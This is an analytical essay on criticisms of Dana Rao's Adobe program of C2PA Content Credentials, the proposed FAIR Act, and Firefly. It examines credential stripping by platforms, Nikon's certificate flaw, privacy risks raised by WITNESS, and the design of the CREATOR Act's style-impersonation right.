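# Criticisms of Dana Rao's program for content provenance and creator protection

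## What Dana Rao proposed, and why

Dana Rao was general counsel of Adobe, the software company behind Photoshop, from June 2018 until late 2024. While there, he promoted a three-part response to generative AI. He wanted media files to carry Content Credentials, which are signed records of how they were made. He wanted Congress to pass a FAIR Act giving artists a federal right against AI impersonation. And he wanted Adobe to offer Firefly, its own image generator, as an example of a system trained with permission. Technologists, photographers, human rights groups, legal scholars and artists have all criticized parts of this program.

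According to Adobe's *Dana Rao* (2024), a company biography, Rao led the legal, security and policy teams and was also chief trust officer. He had trained as an electrical engineer before becoming a patent attorney, and had spent 11 years at Microsoft and six running intellectual property and litigation at Adobe. His background in engineering and law shows in the program, which relies on a technical standard where one might work and asks for new law where none would. Rao announced his departure in September 2024. Gloria Chen, Adobe's chief people officer, filled in until Louise Pentland arrived from the streaming company Roku in 2025 as chief legal officer, according to Global Legal Post's *Photoshop-maker Adobe taps streaming platform Roku for next legal chief*. The positions Adobe has taken since Rao left are the company's rather than his.

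### The argument Rao made to the Senate

Rao set out the whole program on July 12, 2023, before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property. Senator Chris Coons chaired the hearing, the subcommittee's second on AI in two months, and Senator Thom Tillis was the ranking member. The committee's official record, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), lists four other witnesses: Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion; Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University; Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who has worked on Marvel films; and Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group. Brooks defended training on about two billion images from the internet and acknowledged that Stability had no arrangement to pay for them. Ortiz told the senators that AI companies had taken almost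 all of her work without asking. Adobe was in an awkward position between the two because it was offering an image generator to a community of artists, many of whom feared such generators.

Rao (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dana Rao*, first argued that governments should support access to data because larger training sets reduce both errors and bias. He compared an AI model to a brain that knows only what it has encountered, and said that a model trained only on male lawyers will draw a man when a user types "lawyer." He told the senators that Firefly had at first returned only white men for that word. He treated the legality of training on copyrighted work without permission as a question for the courts or Congress, but he leaned toward the developers. He thought training would typically count as "transformative" because a model is software and very different from a picture. Transformative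 use weighs in a defendant's favor under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a license. Rao left open whether the defense would still apply if a model's output was substantially similar to a work in its training set.

Wide access to data leaves artists exposed, and Rao proposed several protections for them. An artist could attach a "Do Not Train" tag to a work, asking AI developers to leave it out of their training sets. The artist's name would stay with the work as it spread online. Artists could sue people who used AI to impersonate them. They might also license their style to the public for a fee, an idea Adobe was then testing with some creators.

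Rao also wanted artists to be able to prove which parts of a picture they had made themselves, because American copyright protects human expression, not ideas. His example was a prompt for a cat driving a 1950s car through the desert. The person supplies the idea, but the software determines the breed of the cat and the color of the sky, so the raw picture may get no copyright. If the artist adds mountains or a second cat by other means, those additions should qualify, as long as the artist can show that they made them.

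Rao warned that the public would believe deepfakes and also stop believing genuine pictures. He told Senator Amy Klobuchar that readers would abandon newspapers that could not prove their photographs were real. He proposed a label stating who made a file, when they made it, and how it was edited. He compared it to the nutrition label on food.

Most of these proposals share one underlying technology. The record that helps a reader judge a news photograph can also hold the "Do Not Train" tag, the artist's name and the log of human and AI contributions. Rao called it a possible "backbone" for his proposals on behalf of creators.

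In *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao also urged Congress to pair protections for creators with support for data access, "whether it is through fair use or other means." When Tillis asked which licensing structures worked for paying copyright owners, Rao replied that he had not yet seen one that appeared to settle compensation, and he pointed to the anti-impersonation right as the most direct answer to the harm. Under that plan, the "Do Not Train" tag is an artist's only protection at the training stage, and the legal remedy applies later, when someone misuses a model's output. Ortiz wanted protection to start with consent, and much of the later dispute is about that difference.

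The plan could not work without other companies, as Rao acknowledged when he told Congress that the technology had to be everywhere. He asked for a law requiring platforms to preserve credentials, and for provenance requirements (provenance is a file's origin and history) on everyone who makes, uses or distributes content. When Coons asked whether Congress should require the "Do Not Train" tag, Rao said that Congress could mandate "the carrying of a tag like that" and that use of the tag was so far voluntary. A mandate to carry the tag would not require anyone to obey it, and for obedience Rao asked only for the "support" of government and industry.

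### How a Content Credential works

Two organizations with similar names develop and promote the technology. Adobe launched the Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) in 2019 as a membership body to promote the use of Content Credentials, and Rao put its membership at 1,500 by the time of the hearing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) writes the technical standard, which anyone may use free of charge. The CAI promotes that standard and builds tools for it, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Adobe sits on C2PA's steering committee with the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Sony and others.

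C2PA (2025) describes the structure of a credential in a white paper, and a news photograph makes a convenient example.

1. The camera records facts about the picture as separate entries, which C2PA calls assertions. They can cover when and where the photographer took it, what has happened to the file since, and whether AI played a part. The standard defines 20 types of assertion and lets others add their own, including a creator's wishes about AI training.

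2. The camera computes a cryptographic hash of the file. A hash is a short string of digits that a formula derives from the file's contents. Change one pixel and the formula gives a different string, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that yields the same one. The camera stores the hash among the assertions, which ties the record to that picture and no other.

3. Next the camera gathers the assertions into a single statement, the claim, and signs it with a private key, a secret number held in the device. It adds a certificate in which an outside authority vouches for the matching public key. The camera can also obtain a time stamp from a separate authority. Without one, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

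4. The package of assertions, claim and signature is the Content Credential. The camera usually embeds it in the file, though a company may also keep a copy online. If a photo editor then crops the picture in Photoshop, Photoshop writes a fresh credential that lists the original as an "ingredient" and notes whether the original's credential passed its checks at that moment. The history builds up in layers.

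5. A reader's software recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. It uses the public key to test the signature. Finally it looks for the authority behind the certificate on a list of trusted authorities.

C2PA introduced its official trust list in its January 2024 specification, half a year after Rao testified. By September 2025, it had tied the list to a conformance program that evaluates products before they can receive certificates. The certificate identifies a product, such as a camera model or an editing program, not the person using it. According to C2PA's *FAQs*, the core standard leaves out the names of people and organizations to protect privacy. A separate working group has written an extension for adding them. Rao's promise that an artist's identity would travel with the work therefore currently depends on tools that support the extension.

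In version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA (2026) distinguishes valid credentials from trusted ones. If a credential is valid, nobody has altered the record since it was signed, and a matching hash shows the same for the picture. A valid credential is also trusted if the signer's certificate traces back to an authority that the viewer's software accepts. If a credential is valid but the signer is unknown, C2PA advises software makers in its design guidance to show a warning that nobody can verify the signer's identity.

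None of these checks establishes whether the picture is true. A camera can sign an unaltered photo of a staged scene, and a signer who enters false facts will still produce a credential with a valid signature. C2PA states in its explainer that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true, accurate or factual. Rao spoke more loosely at the hearing when he told Klobuchar that news organizations must show that their images "are actually true." A credential can help a newspaper prove that a picture came from it and that nobody changed the file afterward, but readers must still decide whether to believe the newspaper.

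An invalid credential is weaker evidence of forgery than it sounds. Someone may have tampered with the file, but a certificate may also have expired, or a photographer may have brightened the picture in a program that does not write credentials. C2PA expects such undocumented edits to be common until many more platforms support the standard. It suggests that software can still display the camera's original record in these cases, with a note that the history is incomplete. If the record itself is malformed or no longer matches the file, C2PA advises software to hide it or report a problem.

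A viewer can conclude nothing from a missing credential. The maker may never have added one, or a platform may have removed it. The software that reads credentials does not examine pictures for signs of AI, so it does not flag a deepfake that lacks one. C2PA says that viewers should not assume anything about a file from the lack of a credential. IPTC hopes that a missing credential will one day be reason enough for doubt, but that would make sense only if honest publishers almost always attached credentials and platforms almost always kept them. This partly explains why Rao wanted Congress involved.

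### The FAIR Act, Firefly and the critics

The FAIR Act takes its name from the Federal Anti-Impersonation Right that Rao proposed at the hearing. It would let people sue anyone who intentionally used AI to imitate their style or likeness for commercial gain, and it would offer statutory damages, which a winner can collect without proving the actual loss. Rao left the exact legal test to Congress.

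Adobe launched Firefly, a family of generative AI models, in March 2023 and markets it as safe for commercial use. It trained the first version mainly on pictures from Adobe Stock, its library of licensed photographs and illustrations, and promised to cover business customers against legal claims over what the model produced. Rao conceded that the narrower training set required extra engineering and testing, and he still asked the government to support data access where licensed material was scarce.

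The critics have different concerns. Technologists and photographers complain that credentials often fail to reach the viewer. Human rights groups and privacy advocates have nearly the opposite worry, that the records may expose too much about the people who make them. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* cites loss of control over personal information and suppression of speech as risks.

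Rao's fellow witnesses raised several objections to the anti-impersonation right. Sag opposed statutory damages, which he thought would attract opportunistic lawyers. Brooks cautioned that it is hard to distinguish improper use of a likeness from free experimentation with style. Harleston, who wanted his own version of a federal right, doubted that commercial gain was always the proper standard, because a deepfake can ruin a singer's reputation without earning anyone money.

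Artists object to the burden of opting out. Ortiz asked how people who do not know that their work is in a dataset could request its removal, and she called for developers to ask first. Photographers and illustrators who supply Adobe Stock question whether they agreed to let Adobe train Firefly on their work and whether Adobe paid them fairly for it.

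## Do Content Credentials reach too little and reveal too much?

Content Credentials are voluntary, and most ways of uploading a picture remove them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a credential as evidence of provenance when present and "silent when absent." A forger has no reason to attach one, so credentials help least with forged files, which are people's main worry.

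Rao was optimistic when he spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in late March 2023. "The implementation is easy," he said, according to the transcript, CSIS's *We Hold These Truths*. Adobe had released its code for others to build on, and Rao urged the audience to press their organizations to publish with credentials. Adoption since then has been slow and uneven.

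### Cameras, publishers and platforms

By June 2025, camera makers and news publishers were each waiting for the other to act first, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. After two weeks of testing a browser extension that displays credentials on web pages, the photography site found it mostly useless because almost no photos online had them. Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, which PetaPixel called backward because proving that a photo is real and unchanged is much easier than proving that one is fake.

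Camera support has improved since. In May 2026, Canon began offering news organizations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa a system that issues certificates and time stamps for two of its camera models (Canon, 2026). *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* (Stout) reports that Sony opened a similar service to individual photographers, under license, in December. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* covers only still images, but it can check that the camera photographed a three-dimensional subject and not a picture on a screen.

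Apple has its own system for signing photographs. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes an iPhone 18 Pro camera mode that signs the picture data at the sensor, then develops the photo on Apple's servers under Apple's signature. Signed photographs could become common without a shared system that lets every reader's software check them.

The platforms are a bigger obstacle than the cameras. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its credential included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI." When they posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings, all eight removed the credential, though one clip is a small sample. Only YouTube disclosed anything, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description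 that viewers had to open. Google, which owns YouTube, sits on C2PA's steering committee, as do Meta and Microsoft, which own three of the other platforms. A Google spokesperson said that adoption would take time.

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, ran larger tests on a related question, how often platforms label AI content for their users. In October 2025, it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms and found correct labels on 169, about a third. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labeling 67%. YouTube labeled about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. These figures do not measure how many credentials survived, because a platform can read a credential, show a label and still discard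 the credential.

IPTC traced some of the failures to mismatched markers. Pinterest recognized OpenAI's credentials but not Google's. Meta's image generator used a separate metadata field, which Instagram sometimes read and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that the platforms have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will. If he is right, the low figures are more the companies' fault than the technology's, but they are still evidence against a plan that relied on those companies to volunteer.

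### Nikon's revoked certificates

A credential that does reach the reader can also mislead. Nikon added credentials to its Z6 III camera on August 27, 2025, confirmed a flaw on September 4 and suspended the service. Adam Horshack, the photographer who discovered the flaw, then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airplane. Nikon later invalidated every certificate it had issued, including those of honest early users. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) includes an email in which Nikon told customers they could no longer use the credentials on their pictures as proof of provenance.

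The problem persisted after Nikon revoked the certificates because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one open-source tool to change the default. Months later, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that Adobe's inspection tool still reported the signature on one of his pictures as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither told the user that Nikon had revoked the certificate. The camera service was still off in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026).

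Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, identified the revocation gap and several others in what they call the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They concluded that the standard does not meet its own security goals and that nobody should yet rely on it for journalism or legal evidence. They found that time stamps could be altered without detection and that companies got products approved largely by reporting their own compliance. One picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot passed its checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, which is longer than the picture remained verifiable.

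The researchers consider C2PA promising, and some of their suggestions went into version 2.3 of the specification and Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns. A valid credential today deserves some weight, but the Nikon case is a good reason not to treat it as proof.

### Rao's answer and the new laws

Rao agreed with his critics that Content Credentials reached too little, and he wanted legislation because he did not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. Four months before he asked the Senate for legislation, he said at CSIS that Europe and India were interested in provenance rules for social media, and that every democracy should require transparency in how media gets shared online.

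His advice to the public is harder to defend. Speaking of videos from relatives, voicemails from chief executives and messages from President Biden, Rao said that people should look for a symbol of authenticity, "and if you don't see it, then you shouldn't believe it." This is a poor rule for social media, though it could work for a White House that signs everything it publishes, on a site that keeps the signatures. Anyone who followed it on the eight platforms in the 2025 test would probably have dismissed genuine videos along with fake ones, because none let users see the credential. The rule also conflicts with C2PA's own guidance on missing credentials.

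Some governments have since acted. A California law from October 2025 will require large platforms to make "conspicuously available" any information indicating that someone altered a file or generated it with AI, according to The Washington Post. The law firm Marks & Clerk notes that the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act took effect at the beginning of August 2026. Indicator reports that India, South Korea and Vietnam have also approved rules on AI labels or are about to apply them. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, told Indicator that its March results showed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously."

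Rules about AI labels cover only part of what Rao wanted. A label can warn viewers about a synthetic video, but it doesn't help a photographer prove that her picture is genuine. For that, she needs the preservation requirement that Rao requested.

### Durable credentials

Engineers have tried to solve the same problem without waiting for the platforms. A durable credential keeps a copy of the full record online and links the picture to it through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint computed from the picture's appearance. If a platform discards the metadata, a checking tool can use either one to find the copy. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) explains that a watermark holds much less information than a credential but can survive long enough to lead back to the fuller record. *CSI Content Credentials*, US defense guidance from January 2025, gave durable credentials particular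 attention.

Watermarks and fingerprints are still voluntary, since a creator or toolmaker has to add the watermark or register the fingerprint. Readers also need a tool that can detect them. When The Washington Post ran its test, OpenAI was already putting invisible markers in Sora videos but kept the detector for internal use. Someone also has to maintain the store of credentials. Adobe says a credential may be kept in the file, in the company's public cloud, or in both.

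For people who did not want to be traced, the platforms' habit of deleting metadata had been an accidental protection. Durable credentials weaken it.

### Names, patterns and logs

WITNESS, a group that helps people use video to defend human rights, raised this concern early, asking in its *Launch of the Content Authenticity Initiative White Paper* (2020) how media could be tracked at scale without harming freedom of expression. WITNESS later joined C2PA, which drew on the group's research for an official assessment of the harms the standard could cause. The group still supports the technology. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented its new report in Geneva in July 2026, called provenance "a key tool for reclaiming trust," according to WITNESS's *Trustworthy by Design*.

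That report, WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, uses seven hypothetical scenarios, not documented cases, to show how credentials could expose people to harm. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes at length the scenario about a documentary filmmaker.

The filmmaker uses editing software that writes Content Credentials because her foreign distributors require it. During setup she enters her name, email address and country, and by default the program attaches her account details to every file she exports. She could turn this off, but the option is in an advanced panel she has never opened, and its wording assumes she knows the C2PA specifications. The setting makes no difference for most of the year. Then she films managers confronting workers who are organizing without official recognition, and decides to send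 the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad. She doesn't know the file contains her details, so she sends it without checking the credential, and the group receives her name with the clip.

The core C2PA standard would not have exposed her. That happened only because her software's maker added the separate identity extension, turned it on by default and hid the switch. Adobe, by contrast, says that a credential shows what the creator "has chosen to share," and its *Customization of Content Credentials* explains that users can select what appears. According to the same page, artists can request that their work not be used to train AI models only after they verify a name or link a social media account, so an artist who wants to stay anonymous cannot make that request.

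C2PA's main protections are that creators are supposed to opt in, and that they or a later editor can redact some sensitive details, such as a location. The World Privacy Forum found that a company building on the standard can override the guidance on opting in, and that some kinds of information cannot be redacted. C2PA acknowledges in its harms assessment that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases, that use of the tools "may result in human rights violations," and that states might abuse the system. Neither protection helps the filmmaker, because she would have to know that her name was included before she could remove it.

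Opting in can also reveal more than a user wants to share. As Rao described the feature at CSIS, a Photoshop user says "I want content credentials on," and the program saves the user's identity, the place, the time and the edits. A photographer might gladly disclose her edits but have good reason to withhold her identity, the place and the time.

Leaving the name out does not always protect people. In another scenario, a human rights organization removes identifying details from footage of war crimes. Elsewhere, where its staff are safer, it publishes under its own name using the same software, so both sets of files carry that software's signature. A hostile government can match the signature in the public archive to the anonymous footage and combine that with what it knows about where the organization works. It can then identify the source because so few people in the region use the software.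 This scenario is more troubling than the filmmaker's because a better default setting would not fix it. WITNESS also describes a state mapping an activist photographer's movements from the times, places and device identifiers in months of published work.

Checking a file can also leave a record. If the checking software contacts an outside server, the server may log the reader's internet address, approximate location and the file being checked. Signing can create similar records when a camera or editing program requests a time stamp. WITNESS says that the C2PA specifications do not require tools to disclose this or to let users refuse. Adobe's promise that its browser extension for viewing credentials "does not track your activity or store data" covers only that extension.

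Supporters of credentials answer that anonymous footage has drawbacks too. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Proving Identity in Provenance* argues that letting creators prove who they are is "essential for restoring trust online." At the CSIS event, Andy Parsons, who ran the initiative at Adobe, gave the example of Ron Haviv, who had smuggled a photograph out of Bosnia during the war of the 1990s. A credential attached decades later documented who was responsible for the image, so that it might one day be used in a war crimes case. Mounir Ibrahim of Truepic, a company that makes provenance tools, recalled United Nations officials dismissing real videos from Syria as fakes.

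Those are serious benefits, but Haviv was a known photographer who wanted his name on the picture. Ibrahim was more careful about people still in danger. Truepic's pilot in Ukraine documented damage to cultural heritage because buildings in known locations carried less risk. Ibrahim's caution is close to what WITNESS is asking for.

### How fixing one problem can worsen the other

Nikon's revoked certificates remained usable partly because of privacy concerns. C2PA made the check for revoked certificates optional, and a tool that does check must query a server about the certificate, which can reveal what someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA got this trade-off wrong. Tools could protect readers better by downloading a list of revoked certificates, but the specification forbids such lists.

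Location data involves a similar compromise. The standard lets a camera leave the location outside the protected part of a file so that a photographer can delete it later, but the researchers showed that someone could also falsify it there without invalidating the signature. They propose extra signatures that would allow deletion and still protect the data. In both cases, better engineering could ease the conflict between security and privacy.

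The conflict over reach seems harder to fix with engineering. Durable credentials help an honest photographer whose metadata a platform has deleted, but they also help anyone trying to trace a source. The human rights group in the WITNESS scenario would be safer if thousands of people nearby used its software, but those people would also create many more records for a government to search.

Rao tended to treat traceability as a benefit. In January 2024, after AI-generated sexual images of Taylor Swift had reached as many as 45 million people, he told Fortune (2024) that credentials could help with such abuse. The magazine added that broad adoption could make it easier to track down people who post the images. But an abuser can choose a program that adds no credential. As long as use is voluntary, the people easiest to trace will include those who did not know about the record or, like the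 filmmaker, had to use the software for work.

A mandate could reduce that imbalance, but its effect on privacy depends on what it covers. The parts of the Sora credential that the newspaper quoted identified a company and disclosed the use of AI. A law requiring platforms to keep and display those facts would have warned viewers without naming whoever made the clip. Rao's proposal went further by requiring platforms to preserve the whole record, including a name that the filmmaker never meant to include. WITNESS warns that a government could make journalists register their identities before their work can carry a verified credential, without any change to C2PA's specifications.

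## Is the anti-impersonation right too narrow, too vague or too kind to Adobe?

A Content Credential can record who made a picture, but it does not stop anyone from imitating that person's work. Rao proposed the FAIR Act to address such imitation. On the day of the Senate hearing, he told Axios (2023) that Adobe had come up with the idea after talking to creators who used its products. They worried that someone would train a model on their work, use it to make imitations and pay them nothing.

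Copyright gives those creators little help. It protects individual pictures, "but copyright doesn't cover style," Rao wrote in September 2023. According to Meyer's (2023) Fortune article, *Adobe wants victims of GenAI impersonation to sue the impersonator*, Rao also argued that this gap in the law hardly mattered when copying a style closely took great skill and time, but that generative AI had changed that.

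The right would cover intentional, commercial imitation, and its statutory damages would mean that an illustrator did not have to show which customers she had lost. Rao was less settled about likeness. His written testimony suggested that a separate right of publicity could cover it, but at the hearing he put style and likeness under one right that "would apply to everybody." According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he expected senators to work out the test for impersonation through "6 months of deliberation."

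### What the right leaves out

The FAIR Act would not restrict training, so an AI company could copy an illustrator's whole portfolio without giving her a claim under the act. Karla Ortiz and many other artists object to the copying itself.

Adobe made its clearest case for this choice after Rao had left, in *Striking the right bargain for creativity and innovation*, an article it paid Axios to publish. Adobe argues that the courts will decide whether training is fair use and will probably allow some of it, so Congress should deal with what models produce, where it can help artists however the courts rule. That is a sensible political strategy, but it does nothing for an illustrator whose publisher stops hiring her because a model can produce adequate covers in no particular style.

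Jeffrey Harleston of Universal Music objected to limiting the right to commercial uses, and his objection gained official support in July 2024. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* recommended a federal right against realistic copies of faces and voices that covers both commercial and non-commercial uses, because critics often blame the commercial requirement in state publicity laws for those laws' failures. The two kinds of use are also hard to tell apart online, where a post that looks personal may be part of a paid campaign.

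Rao told Senator Coons that a focus on commercial benefit would help clarify which harm the law addressed. That answer is weak for likeness and undercuts his promise to protect everybody. A private person who finds fake sexual images of herself online often faces a harasser who isn't selling anything. A commercial limit makes more sense for style, since the harm Rao described was lost income, and it would prevent lawsuits against students and fans who copy an artist for practice.

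### Defining a style

Ben Brooks of Stability AI thought courts might be the right place to distinguish misuse of a likeness from experiments with style. He saw a better case for legislation on likeness, especially voices.

The Copyright Office, which cited Adobe's proposal in a footnote, took the artists' complaint seriously but declined to recommend federal protection for style "at this time." One person had told it that, in November 2023, the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI imitation. Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that later artists need to be free to build on earlier styles. Copyright does not protect ideas, and a style is hard to separate from the particular works that show it. The Office thought that other laws, including the ban on passing off one's goods as someone else's, might already cover the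 worst cases, and it was willing to reconsider if they proved inadequate.

Rao's main safeguard was an intent requirement. In *Why AI?*, Rao wrote that the FAIR Act should protect artists from deliberate impersonation "while also preserving the ability to evolve and innovate style." The requirement protects an artist who arrives at a similar look independently, but it does not settle whether the look belongs to the person suing. Someone can deliberately copy an illustrator's thick outlines and flat colors even if hundreds of other illustrators use them too.

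Lawyers raised the same problem in June 2026 about the CREATOR Act, a House bill that would write a similar idea into law. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Mak (2026), in *Congress wants artists to own their aesthetic*, that some elements of a style are common to a genre while others are recognizably one person's. Landymore's *New Law Would Give Artists Sweeping Protections Against AI Stealing Their Work* reports that Mark Lee, an intellectual property attorney, thought the ambiguity would make the law unenforceable. Many artists worry that well-funded companies would exploit that uncertainty to defeat their claims, according to My Modern Met's *This New Law Could Finally Give Artists Legal Protection Against AI Theft*.

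Representative Beth Van Duyne, the bill's sponsor, told Axios that it relies on an "ordinary observer test," meaning an ordinary person could easily spot the imitation (*Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft*, 2026). An ordinary person can judge whether two pictures look alike, but may not know how many other artists work the same way. Representative Yvette Clarke, a cosponsor, suggested an independent arbitrator to assess artists' claims, but the bill does not create one.

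### How the CREATOR Act would work

U.S. Congress' *CREATOR Act* (2026) protects an artist's "distinctive visual characteristics." These are identifiable elements that, taken together, appear consistently in the artist's published work and that the public associates with the artist. The act does not protect genres, movements or commonly used styles. Adobe championed the bill, but it differs in several ways from what Rao proposed to the Senate.

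| | Rao's FAIR Act (2023) | CREATOR Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Everybody | Visual artists, their heirs and anyone who acquires the right |
| What it protects | Style and likeness | Style only, against AI imitation in still images |
| Commercial purpose | Required | Free public posting may also count |
| Makers of AI tools | Liability mostly a matter for contracts | Liable if they build and promote a tool for imitation |
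| Statutory damages | Yes, with no amount given | $10,000 to $150,000 per work |
| After the artist's death | Not addressed | 10 years, renewable up to 50 |

Suppose a man prompts a general-purpose image generator for a lighthouse at dusk in the style of a named living illustrator. He makes 20 pictures this way and sells prints through an online marketplace. The illustrator finds them and sues.

She must first show that the pictures are "stylistic impersonations." The prompt helps her a great deal, because the bill treats naming an artist in a prompt as evidence of intentional imitation. It would also help her prove that he acted knowingly, which the bill requires. She must then show that each picture reproduces a combination of her distinctive characteristics in a way that is likely to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or her approval, or to affect the market for her work. Either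 effect is enough, so he could label every print as an AI imitation and still lose if the prints drew away her buyers.

Lee's prediction looks too pessimistic for a case like this one. The seller's prompt identifies the illustrator, so the court only has to decide whether the seller captured what is distinctive about her work. Lee's objection is stronger when the seller describes a look without naming anyone, or when the illustrator's style closely resembles her colleagues'.

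If she wins, the court can order him to stop, and she can choose either statutory damages or her actual losses plus his profits. The bill sets statutory damages at $10,000 to $100,000 per work for a commercial actor who intentionally impersonated an artist's style, and at $50,000 to $150,000 for willful violations that involve intentional targeting and commercial exploitation. For 20 pictures, that is $200,000 to $2 million in the lower tier and $1 million to $3 million in the higher one. The tiers are hard to tell apart because anyone who typed an illustrator's name and sold the results would seem to qualify for the higher one, though the court must weigh factors such as the scale of the sales and the harm to her business.

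The marketplace can avoid liability by removing the pictures promptly when she sends a valid notice. It must also have an agent to receive notices and a policy of banning repeat violators, but it does not have to search for imitations itself. If the seller swears that the removal was a mistake, the marketplace may restore the pictures after 10 to 14 business days unless she has gone to court.

The company that made the image generator would almost certainly not be liable to her. To hold the provider of a general-purpose system liable, she would have to prove both that it intentionally configured the system to imitate a specifically identified artist and that it expressly marketed the system as able to do so. The system's ability to imitate her is not enough, and neither are a user's independent actions. Mak's report that artists could sue AI platforms that knowingly allow imitation is true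 of a service that hosts the pictures and ignores a valid notice, but not of a company that only supplies the model, even if it knows that thousands of people type her name.

She also could not use the quality of the imitations to show that the company had trained on her work. The bill bars any "presumption, inference, or evidentiary showing" about training based on a system's mere capacity to produce a resemblance, and she cannot base a claim on training alone. The Dieline's *How The CREATOR Act Does and Doesn’t Protect Creators From AI Theft* made the lack of protection against training one of its main points about the bill. The evidence rule may matter more, because its wording does not confine it to suits under the CREATOR Act. An AI company might try to invoke it in a copyright case, where a convincing imitation could help an artist show what the company had copied. The company would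 have to overcome a clause saying that the Act does not limit copyright protection.

### Is the bill as narrow as Adobe says?

Adobe's *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* calls the bill "carefully scoped and narrowly focused," and says it targets deliberate commercial impersonation without restricting artistic influence, parody or fan work. The newsletter Tedium (2026) was wary of the idea. It agreed that the bill seemed narrowly tailored on a quick reading, but compared it to the guitar maker Fender's attempt to protect a style.

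Adobe's description fits the protections for model makers better than the rules for users. The bill protects general artistic influence, and it protects parody of the artist unless someone sells an imitation meant to mislead, but its exclusions do not mention fan work. The right covers public distribution as well as commercial exploitation, and public distribution includes posting a picture online "whether for sale or otherwise." A fan who posts free AI pictures in a favorite illustrator's style could therefore face a claim if the pictures misled viewers or affected her market. The fan would have some defenses. A court might decide that the bill reaches only commercial distribution, and the statutory damages apply only to commercially exploited works. But the bill could have excluded fan work in a few words.

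Grimmelmann also worried about the lack of a fair use exception. He acknowledged that the bill is "very intent focused," but thought it could punish someone who starts from an artist's style and turns it into something original. The listed exclusions help critics, teachers and journalists more than that person. The new work would avoid liability if it no longer reproduced the artist's distinctive combination of features, but it might take an expensive lawsuit to establish that.

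### Damages and the sale of the right

Matthew Sag feared that statutory damages would attract opportunistic lawyers and wanted artists to have injunctions and actual damages instead. Jennifer Rothman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, disagreed with him in *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI* and credited Rao with recognizing the problem that statutory damages solve. Rothman wrote that statutory damages are usually the best way, and sometimes the only way, for ordinary people to recover money and get legal help. California had adopted them for people whose identities had no obvious market value and who would struggle to prove a loss.

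The example of the lighthouse prints supports both professors. An illustrator might never be able to show which buyers she had lost, and few lawyers would take her case for a share of the profits on 20 prints. Yet a seller who had earned a few hundred dollars could owe a million. The bill doesn't let artists who win recover their legal fees, but an artist who knowingly misrepresents a picture as an impersonation in a takedown notice must pay the other side's fees and losses, plus at least $5,000. Failing to evaluate the picture reasonably may count as knowing misrepresentation. Because style is hard to define, that risk could discourage honest artists from sending notices. Lowering the minimum award and granting legal fees to artists who win would partly address both professors' concerns.

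Rothman was more worried about who would end up owning the right. She argued that if people can transfer rights in their identity, a law meant to protect them will leave them more open to exploitation. The Copyright Office shared this concern about digital copies of people. It recommended letting people license their faces and voices, perhaps for five or ten years at a time, but not sell the rights outright, because someone might lose control for decades through a decision made early in a career.

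In his Senate testimony, Rao proposed that artists license their styles. He did not discuss outright sale, which the CREATOR Act allows. Landymore raised the possibility that a company like Disney could use the law to claim everything as its "style." That would be difficult to do directly, because the bill defines an artist as a human individual. But a studio could require its illustrators to sign over their rights as a condition of work. An illustrator who agreed might later need the studio's permission to sell AI-assisted pictures in her own style. This seems to me a more serious flaw than the vagueness, and easier for Congress to fix.

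### Whom the artist can sue

Meyer argued that the FAIR Act would benefit Adobe and its peers because it targeted the impersonator rather than the company that sold the tool. Rao had written in his answers to Senator Tillis that the person misusing the tool should be accountable, and that the tool's liability should "typically be decided on a contractual basis" between the user and the provider. That contract can determine which of the two pays a legal bill, but it gives the artist, who is not a party to it, no claim against either.

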